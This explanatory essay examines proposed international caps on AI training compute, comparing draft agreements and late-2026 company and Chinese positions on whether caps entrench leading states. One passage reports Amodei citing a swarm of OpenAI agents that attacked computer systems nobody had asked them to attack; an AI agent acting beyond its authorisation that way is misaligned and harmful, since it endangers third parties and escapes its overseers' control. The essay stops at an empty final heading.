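# Caps on new AI training and the advantages they leave in place

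## What a cap on AI training limits and what it leaves in place

A training cap prohibits anyone from training a new AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed several international agreements based on such caps, to hold back AI development until people know how to keep very capable systems under control.

Suppose a cap on AI training took effect tomorrow. State A already has the largest models in the world, while State B has smaller ones and had planned to train a much bigger one next year. The cap would cancel B's plan and A's plan for a successor. But A's companies would still sell access to their existing models, its army and laboratories would still use them, and its data centres would keep running. B would be bound by the same cap but have only its smaller models to use.

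How much that should count against the rule depends first on which parts of AI a training cap limits. Explaining this requires a few terms.

### Training, post-training and inference

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training. Software feeds the model an enormous amount of text, images or other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This main stage is called pretraining. Post-training is any further training, for instance on worked examples, on people's ratings of the model's answers, or on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Inference is running the trained model, whether to reply to a customer or to have an AI agent repair a piece of software.

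The usual measure of a training run is FLOP, or floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic steps it uses. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish this from FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. A cluster of chips running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A cap in FLOP therefore limits the total number of operations, whether a developer performs them quickly on many chips or slowly on a few.

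FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, stands in for capability, which is much harder to measure before a model exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the reasoning for this substitution. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Computation is also practical to regulate because it requires physical chips, which a handful of suppliers make and inspectors can count. And because computation is an input, a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global "pause button" for large training runs, fairly call the measure pragmatic and indirect.

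Training computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability, in several ways that affect who gains from a cap. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, a range so wide that nobody can say how long a given threshold would work as its drafters intended. Scholefield and colleagues record a disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pretraining or also the computation used in post-training and in running the model. If it counts only pretraining, the owner of a large model may keep improving it after the cap takes effect. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued early that year that if progress comes less and less from bigger pretraining runs, rules that assume the opposite will miss their target. It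 acknowledged that observers disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled.

A cap on training also leaves inference, the running of trained models, in place. Reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer, so an owner can get more out of a fixed model by using more chips on each question. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to train but only a few to run. If one copy needs eight, the 10,000 chips freed by a cancelled training run could run 1,250 copies of last year's model at once.

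### Flow and stock

Economists distinguish a flow, which is activity over a period, from a stock, which is what has accumulated by a given date. New training runs and chip purchases are flows, while existing models and the chips already in data centres are stocks. A leading state, whose developers are at the AI frontier, typically holds more of both stocks than a trailing state, whose developers are behind it.

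Four stocks matter here:

- **Models.** Finished weights let their holder do useful work at once, with no further training. They are also cheap to keep: Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.
- **Installed compute.** The AI chips already in data centres let their holder run existing models at scale, post-train them, and start a large new run quickly if the cap ever lapses.
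- **Talent.** People who know how to build these systems let their holder find better methods, and so get more capability out of whatever amount of computation the rule allows.
- **Data.** Large collections of good text, code and records of use let their holder train better models at any permitted size.

AI chips are more concentrated than talent. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think-tank analysis of an American rule on chip exports, accepts that most AI data-centre capacity is in the United States and the partner countries that the rule favoured. By contrast, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal for countries outside the two AI superpowers, counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries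 other than the United States and China. That figure somewhat overstates those countries' position, because it includes people who were born in one of them and now work in California. It still shows that a trailing state may have a claim on skilled people long before it has the chips to employ them.

A training cap alone stops only one flow, that of new models above the line. It does not stop anyone from buying chips, hiring researchers or collecting data, and it leaves all four stocks in place. Drafters who want those limits have to add them separately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further than most in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human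 survival. Their example agreement would put large groups of chips under monitoring and restrict some research as well as training, but it "allows existing chips to keep existing" and lets people go on using today's models. Its drafters treat this as a merit because it keeps the benefits of current AI and makes the deal easier to accept.

Any stock in place when the rule starts counts as existing, so a state that expects a cap has a reason to build up first. Barnett raises the possibility that governments will stockpile chips in advance to keep some unmonitored capacity after the restrictions begin.

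### The entrenchment charge and the first reply to it

The entrenchment charge is the objection that safety limits protect those already ahead and stop others from catching up. In its simplest form, it is a claim about the leaders' motives. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that whoever is ahead, and finds it harder to stay there, will "want everyone else to slow down". Ma predicted that no company would really slow down, though each wants the others to.

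Ma was talking about American AI companies. Days earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He promised that a coordinated slowdown could allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, and that the Chinese foreign ministry complained about fearmongering and confrontation. A state newspaper in Beijing has its own reasons to read the essay uncharitably, but the promise to keep the American lead is in Amodei's text, and it is enough to explain why people in a trailing state would object.

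Americans have made the charge too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company asking for a slowdown was then winning the race, and doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Defenders of the American export rule had said that it hurt only a few states, since hardly any others were serious contenders in AI. CSIS answered that Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had AI plans that depended on getting more chips. The charge is most sympathetic when it concerns countries like these, which lose the chance to become contenders and are then told they never would have.

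None of these three targets is a training cap. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and the export rule bound buyers abroad while American companies kept building. A defender of a cap can therefore reply that a cap binds the leaders too. The MIRI draft forbids large new training runs in both the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. A leader that wanted only to hold others back would hardly forbid itself its next model when export controls would leave its own laboratories free.

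A cap on AI training requires the leading companies and states to give up their most valuable future product. This is a strong answer to the accusation of bad faith, because people running a trick do not usually accept such a loss. But the cap limits only what the leaders may do from now on, and a trailing state may be objecting to what they already have. Similarly, if a port bans the building of new trawlers, the rule binds every captain equally, but a captain who already has forty boats can keep using them.

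Suppose state A's best model took 10^26 FLOP to train, state B's took 10^24, and a cap now bars both from using more than 10^25 to train a new model. B can still gain by training a model with ten times the compute of its current best, but the cap will then hold it a factor of ten below A. A keeps a model that nobody may now lawfully build. Although the cap applies equally to both states, it bars B from closing A's lead by matching its training compute, which B might otherwise have done.

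It does not follow that B is worse off than it would have been without the cap. Write a state's stock next year as

S(next year) = S(this year) + N − L,

where N is what the state adds during the year and L is what it loses, as chips wear out or old models go out of date. Without a cap, A's lead over B grows whenever A adds more than B does, net of losses. With a cap that sets N to zero for both, the lead changes only through the losses. Freezing the flow therefore helps a trailing state that was falling further behind and hurts one that was catching up. Both descriptions have some evidence behind them in the case of China. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and Ma's complaint rests on just that sort of convergence. Amodei, on the other hand, holds that AI's growing role in building the next generation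 of AI has sped the field up sharply since the summer of 2026, which would favour whoever has the best models now. A country with no frontier developer at all has a different grievance again, because for it the cap may close a door that it had not yet reached.

### Grandfathering, cutoff dates and drawdown

The trailing state objects to what lawyers call grandfathering, which means exempting from a rule whatever existed before the rule took effect. A city grandfathers old wood stoves when it bans new ones but lets residents keep those they have. A training cap that leaves earlier models alone grandfathers them, whether or not its drafters use the word.

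Every such exemption needs a cutoff date to decide what or who is exempt. If two identical models finish training on either side of that date, only the earlier one is lawful. A cutoff date can also apply to states. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

A drawdown, the opposite of an exemption, is a required reduction of a stock by destroying it, switching it off, limiting its use or sharing it. In the equation, a cap acts on N and a drawdown forces L up. An agreement can include either without the other. It could also start with the cap and promise a drawdown later, but then the trailing states would have to decide how much to rely on that promise.

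### Proposals and present commitments

No international training cap is in force as of December 2026. At a September summit in Washington, the two leading states, the United States and China, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned further talks (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither deal restricts the size of training runs. The American accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and deals with matters such as independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre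 expansion*, 2026).

The limits that do bind are one-sided, because the state that is ahead is restricting its rival's supply of compute. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Chinese officials will read any American proposal for a common cap with these restrictions in mind.

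Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines American legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving their own successors. It rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and supports maintaining export controls. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist, and the two governments have signed nothing close to it since.

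For now, whether a cap would entrench existing leads can only be judged from draft proposals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys the conditions under which such agreements might end, which bears on how long a lead preserved by a cap would last. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts eight proposals by their rules on computation. Four would ban training runs above a set size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The other four concentrate on how inspectors would check compliance and leave the limit unspecified.

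## How proposed caps treat existing models and chips

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of the proposals that set a numerical cap. It lets owners keep the models and chips they already have.

### Existing models under the MIRI draft

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require prior approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted.

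The draft sets a separate limit for old models. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, whatever the method, and bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Without that definition, a company halfway through a 10^26 FLOP run could stop the day before the cutoff, call the result a finished model and present the rest of the run as an update.

No clause requires anyone to delete a model or stop running one. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the same draft, says about 30 models exceed 10^25 FLOP, the first of which was GPT-4. All of these models would remain legal to use, but nobody could legally train another on the same scale.

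Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving existing models in place. Many are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. A government cannot recall files stored on thousands of private drives, but it can prevent large modifications to the models, because those require large clusters of chips.

The argument is sound for open-weight models but does not cover closed ones. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, so a government could order the developer to delete them or shut the service down. For closed models, the draft has to rely on its other reason, that people benefit from today's AI services and that running them looks safe. Scher and colleagues were judging the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They also wrote that if someone had already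 trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training.

An agreement signed now would exempt newer models than the proposals were written to exempt. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI was surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. Negotiators would have to decide again whether running the latest models is safe. If they decided it was not, limiting inference for safety would also reduce the leaders' advantage, since the leaders own most of those models.

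As worded, the post-training limit of 10^23 applies to a single run, so an owner could try to improve an old model through a long series of smaller runs. Runs above 10^22 may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors may refuse them, but runs below 10^22 need no approval. The owner of the largest model would have the best starting point for these unapproved runs.

Two of the precedents in the draft went further than the draft does. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 to show that a limit can be set below what states already have. Both treaties capped existing stocks, so the first made its signatories scrap dozens of warships, and the second required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The draft's limit of 10^24 applies only to new training runs and does not require states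 to scrap existing models. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, also on their list, is a closer precedent because it capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and left the two countries' arsenals as they were.

### Chips, factories and research under the MIRI draft

The draft measures computing power against Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the agreement's technical body. Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location, type and quantity, and would then update the register every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

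Private companies would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to ship them to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. One method is to slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods requires them to exchange far more data than inference does. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

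Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips but decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the use of those chips. Chip production would also continue, but only at factories that inspectors can track. The agreement's governing council could limit yearly output to what is needed to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth.

In the earlier equation, replacement sets N equal to L, so the stock does not shrink as chips wear out. If the new chips go to whoever owned the old ones, a state with a hundred times as many chips as its neighbour keeps that ratio indefinitely. The clause has no rule for dividing the permitted output, so later negotiators could give trailing states more of it, but the draft does not require this.

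The research rules close another way of catching up by restricting work on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chip designs, and on advances in chipmaking. Medical, industrial and other specialised research remains unrestricted. Leaders lose the most in absolute terms because they have the most researchers working on the restricted problems, but a trailing state short of chips has a greater need for methods that use fewer of them.

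States outside the agreement would get the harshest treatment. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell them even ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also, if necessary, stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models online. They intend the difference in treatment to give states a reason to join. A state with few chips that stayed out in protest at the terms would therefore give up most of its chance of getting more.

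### Two states with a veto

The governing body is the Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as members. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto proposals from the technical body, including changes to the FLOP limits. The head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. According to MIRI, amending the main text requires all Council members to agree.

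The Council could admit more states, and Scher and colleagues expect some powerful ones to bargain for a seat. They defend the small membership by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and makes the agreement quick to adjust. Both points are reasonable, since an agreement that the United States or China opposed would not last.

The veto also applies to individual projects, because a training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, well under the cap, would need approval from two foreign governments. American and Chinese developers would also need the other country's approval, but their own governments would have something to trade for it.

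Sales of chip-making machines between members need the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto them. An American veto would matter more to China than a Chinese veto would to the United States, because China's chip industry has been trying to obtain advanced machines from abroad and the main suppliers are American companies or their partners.

### The limits in other drafts

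The number of existing models a cap exempts depends on where it is set relative to them. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in four 2025 drafts: the MIRI draft, the "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

| Draft | Bans training above | Requires monitoring or a licence above | Rule on further training of a finished model | Bans computing faster than |
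|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | No limit listed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit listed | No limit listed | No limit listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No limit listed | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27. By the 2025 counts, a cap of 10^24 would exempt 50 to 100 existing models, and a cap of 10^25 would exempt about 30. A cap of 10^27 would exempt only models above that level, if any existed when it took effect.

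The two more permissive drafts are stricter than the MIRI draft only in the last column. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a limit of 10^19 corresponds to roughly 10,000 of them working together, and 10^20 to roughly 100,000. Read literally, those limits apply to machines that companies have already built. A company with a larger cluster would keep its chips but would have to divide them into smaller clusters or run them more slowly. Of the four drafts, the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead allow limits on how many chips factories produce.

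### Three developers under two caps

Suppose developer A has a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, developer B has an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and developer C has no model of its own. A has 100,000 H100 chips, B has 10,000 and C has 1,000, and all three are in member states. B's training compute is about the figure Scher and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The chip counts and A's training compute are only illustrative.

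The training times below follow Scher and colleagues in assuming that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. Real runs on very large clusters would lose some time to faults and to coordination between chips.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the start | Closed, 5 × 10^26 | Open-weight, 4 × 10^24 | None |
| **Cap of 10^24:** largest new model | 1/500 of its present one | 1/4 of its present one | 10^24 |
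| Time to train it | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| **Cap of 10^27:** largest new model | 2 times its present one | 250 times its present one | 10^27 |
| Time to train it | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |

Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP, all three may keep and run what they have. A and B may each post-train their old models with up to 10^23 FLOP. If the American and Chinese inspectors agree, C may train a new model with 10^24 FLOP, which takes its 1,000 chips less than two weeks.

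C can do better by downloading B's model, which was trained with four times as much computation as C may now use to train a model. C may also post-train it with up to 10^23 FLOP. The exemption for B's model therefore helps C almost as much as it helps B. A has not published its model, so C can use it only as A's customer, on A's terms. B can never lawfully train its equal. A's model stays 125 times ahead in training compute of the best model available to the others.

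A cap below the level of existing models therefore lets some parties keep models that others may not build. The cap makes the chip gap matter less for new training, since even C can reach the limit quickly, but A can still use its spare chips to run its old model on a large scale.

Under the cap of 10^27, no developer in the example has an exempt model. B may train a model 250 times as large as its present one, while A may only double, so the cap allows B to catch up with A completely. But A could reach the cap in four months, while B would need a little over three years and C thirty-two years. A cap above existing models lets a trailing developer catch up only if it has or can buy enough chips. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal would also require a licence above 10^25, so B and C would need a regulator's permission for most of the increase up to the cap.

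A limit on computing speed would change the result if it applied to the machines used for a training run. At 10^19 FLOP per second, the figure in *A Narrow Path*, nobody could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than about three years, however many chips they owned. A would then be no faster than B on any single run. At 10^20 FLOP per second, Aguirre's figure, A would still finish in about four months, and the limit would not help B.

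Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap of 10^25 falls between the existing models of states A and B in the earlier example, so only A would hold an exempt model.

A cap high enough that no existing model needs an exemption would be best for equal treatment, but safety is a reason to set it lower. Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the leading models of mid-2025 because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. Once somebody trains a model above 10^27, a cap at that level would also create a class of exempt models.

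### The company proposals of late 2026

The heads of the leading American AI companies have proposed a different kind of limit. Amodei's November outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

Some of these proposals would affect finished models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for models on sale. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Unlike a training cap alone, the speed limit restricts what an owner may do with a new model, but it covers only one use and is temporary.

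An earlier proposal of Amodei's would go further. In June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse releases that fail safety standards. Reversing a release would be a kind of drawdown, since it takes a finished model out of use. But it would depend on whether the model was dangerous, not on who was ahead, so a leader with safe models would lose nothing. The export controls that Amodei wants to keep limit China's stock of chips but not America's.

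OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles, that these limits should evolve and that developers should demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new threshold of capability.

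Altman and Brockman point to perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He regards training a good predictor as the source of most of what AI models can do, and wants developers to use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

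Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

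A perplexity limit would treat latecomers differently from how a FLOP cap would, because a developer with few chips and good algorithms could reach the same loss as one with many chips. The limit would therefore not penalise B for having trained its first model late. A limit meant for superintelligence would presumably allow models more capable than any now in use. It would then work like the 10^27 cap in the example. No company would need an exemption, every company could train models up to the limit, and those with the most chips would be likely to reach it first.

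A threshold that developers may not cross without proof of safeguards could hold them back for a long time, so Downes goes too far in thinking the proposal amounts to no limits at all. How long it held them back would depend on who judged the proof, and according to The Rupture Brief, the Altman and Brockman essay names no outside verifier.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scales are not comparable. Nobody could therefore say which existing models were already past a shared limit. Kaplan also warned that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for high-scoring answers. Kaplan called that possibly "a more dangerous path".

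In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal capability index GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Under a limit on perplexity alone, the two models would count as equal, and a company that had already reached the limit could keep improving its model in the same way.

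## The view that such a cap deepens the leaders' advantage

Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the example above, developer A kept a model with 125 times the training compute of the best model its rivals could use. On one view, the cap makes the leaders more secure than they would be with no rule. Critics in Beijing, Washington and elsewhere made parts of this argument during 2026, mostly against proposals to slow or pause AI development. Like a training cap, those proposals would hold back new models and leave old ones in use.

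### From a head start to a legal privilege

The argument begins with the scarcity a cap creates. A frontier model normally loses value quickly because rivals match it and its developer replaces it. A cap set below the largest existing models prevents both, so the owner of a model allowed to stay in use above the cap keeps a product that would otherwise have become outdated. Holders of taxi licences gain in the same way when a city stops issuing new ones.

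Other countries could still pay to use the spared model, but they could not count on keeping access. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from every customer. A country that loses access today can try to build a substitute, but a low cap would make it illegal to build one as large.

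The cap also blocks the usual way to catch up, which is to train a model on the leader's scale. One alternative is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China published in May, describes distillation as a way to get near the frontier at a fraction of the cost, so some of it might fit under a FLOP cap. But Anthropic wants American law to state that harvesting a model's answers through fraudulent accounts is illegal. Castillo and Chan report that American security agencies have accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, while China's commerce ministry says many AI companies use the technique. If governments enforced a ban on distillation alongside a cap, a trailing developer would have to rely on better algorithms, and the MIRI draft restricts research on those too.

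AI leaders currently have to keep improving their models to stay ahead, and Chinese models have come close to American ones. If a treaty banned new models above a certain size, a developer that matched the leader would be breaking the law, and inspectors and trade penalties would protect a lead that the leader once had to defend by itself. India has long objected to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

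Changing the rules later would require the leaders' consent. An agreement needs the strongest states to join, so they tend to end up in charge of it. The MIRI draft, for example, gives the United States and China vetoes. To change the rules, these states would have to vote away an advantage that the rules protect. Anthropic expects a lead to bring influence over the rules, and describes a large American lead in 2028 as "critical breathing room for democracies to set the rules and norms" for frontier AI.

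The scarcity argument applies mainly to closed models above a low cap, since anyone may download a spared open-weight one.

### Anthropic's plan to lock in a lead

Anthropic's May paper is the best evidence that a leading company wants to keep its country ahead. In it, the company wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" if they acted soon. The company argued that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and repression, that AI will shape the military balance, and that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing. It noted that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year.

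Anthropic asked for action in three areas:

- **Chips.** The United States should stop chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It should also spend more on enforcement.
- **Models.** It should punish and deter distillation, and help American companies share information about it.
- **Exports.** It should promote American AI abroad, which would deny Chinese companies the foreign customers they need to compete on cost.

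Nothing on the list limits what an American company may train, so the paper shows an intention to entrench a lead but does not show that caps are the way to do it.

Anthropic's preference for negotiating from a lead still gives a trailing state reason to worry about caps. Anthropic says that the prospects for safety talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage, and that a lead is a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. If Washington followed that advice and then agreed to a cap in 2028, the agreement would take effect when American models were one to two years ahead, and a low cap on new training would not affect those existing models. Anthropic does not propose this sequence, but a Chinese negotiator could hardly ignore the possibility.

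### Amodei's September essay and the Chinese replies

In September, Amodei combined a slowdown and the chip controls in one plan. He cited as reasons the recent acceleration in AI progress and the behaviour of a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

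Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington to keep the chip restrictions, withhold chipmaking equipment from China, and crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad.

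The essay came out on a Saturday, and the Chinese government responded by Monday. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and called for all parties to work together. The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. An editorial in Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

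The experts whom Global Times quoted mostly attacked Amodei's motives. According to Qi, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade said that talk of runaway AI gives companies an excuse for huge investments that have not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking in which Americans expect others to push them down if they fall behind. According to Stan, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained more specifically that Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, while asking for limits on chips, computing power and models that would slow China down and widen the American lead.

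A state newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom Castillo and Chan interviewed, raised the same difficulty. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Chip controls would hold China back with or without a cap, but they would also change the effect of a cap. Under the cap of 10^27 in the earlier example, developer B could catch up quickly only by buying more chips, and A's government could block the sale. A cap that set the same limit for both sides would then favour whichever side controlled the supply of chips.

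Beijing acknowledged that AI is dangerous. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay the same weekend the essay appeared, listing six main risks from AI, including threats to the country's political system. Chinese advisers took a similar position at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, after Amodei and Altman had published new essays. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount." Gao wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals.

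Another speaker, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). He favoured strict safety rules like those in civil aviation, along with mandatory reporting of incidents. Gong had already argued in an October interview with Caixin, *对话龚克* (2026), that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger of all. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the Hong Kong discussion, was more cautious, warning that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

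Neither Gao nor Gong complained about existing models. They wanted to keep building, and leaving the pace to the market would not reduce the leaders' stocks of those models either. But Gao's alternative, a rule about what a system can do, would avoid one problem with a cap. It would apply to old and new models alike, so it would not need a cutoff date.

### The charge between companies

The critics who come closest to the argument about stocks were discussing competition between companies. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report that called for the leading AI laboratories to slow down or pause frontier training together, on conditions that included verification and participation by well-resourced laboratories in several countries. An analysis by five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre collects the objections to the proposal.

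Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape to protect its position, or to slow competitors and make room for its own development. The Fudan researchers report that analysts predicted a pause would immediately raise the barriers for new companies and so extend Anthropic's advantage. It would have that effect whatever Anthropic intended. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after its call, so a pause that began the next day would not have affected either model.

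David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected mainly to Anthropic's motive. He accused the company of comparing AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, so that the government would protect the company's position. He thought the real target was cheaper open-source models. In Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", though in September he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

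The Fudan researchers also find the timing suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing three days before it proposed the pause, and Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month halt to the largest training runs. In September he said a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour by studying them. That is a reasonable explanation, and the approaching listing does not refute it.

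Faisal reports that Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and clean up training data. Altman said that OpenAI's own slowdown had come "at a real competitive cost". A six-week delay is small compared with a ban on the next model, but it is hard to reconcile with Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would really slow down.

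### Objections from other countries

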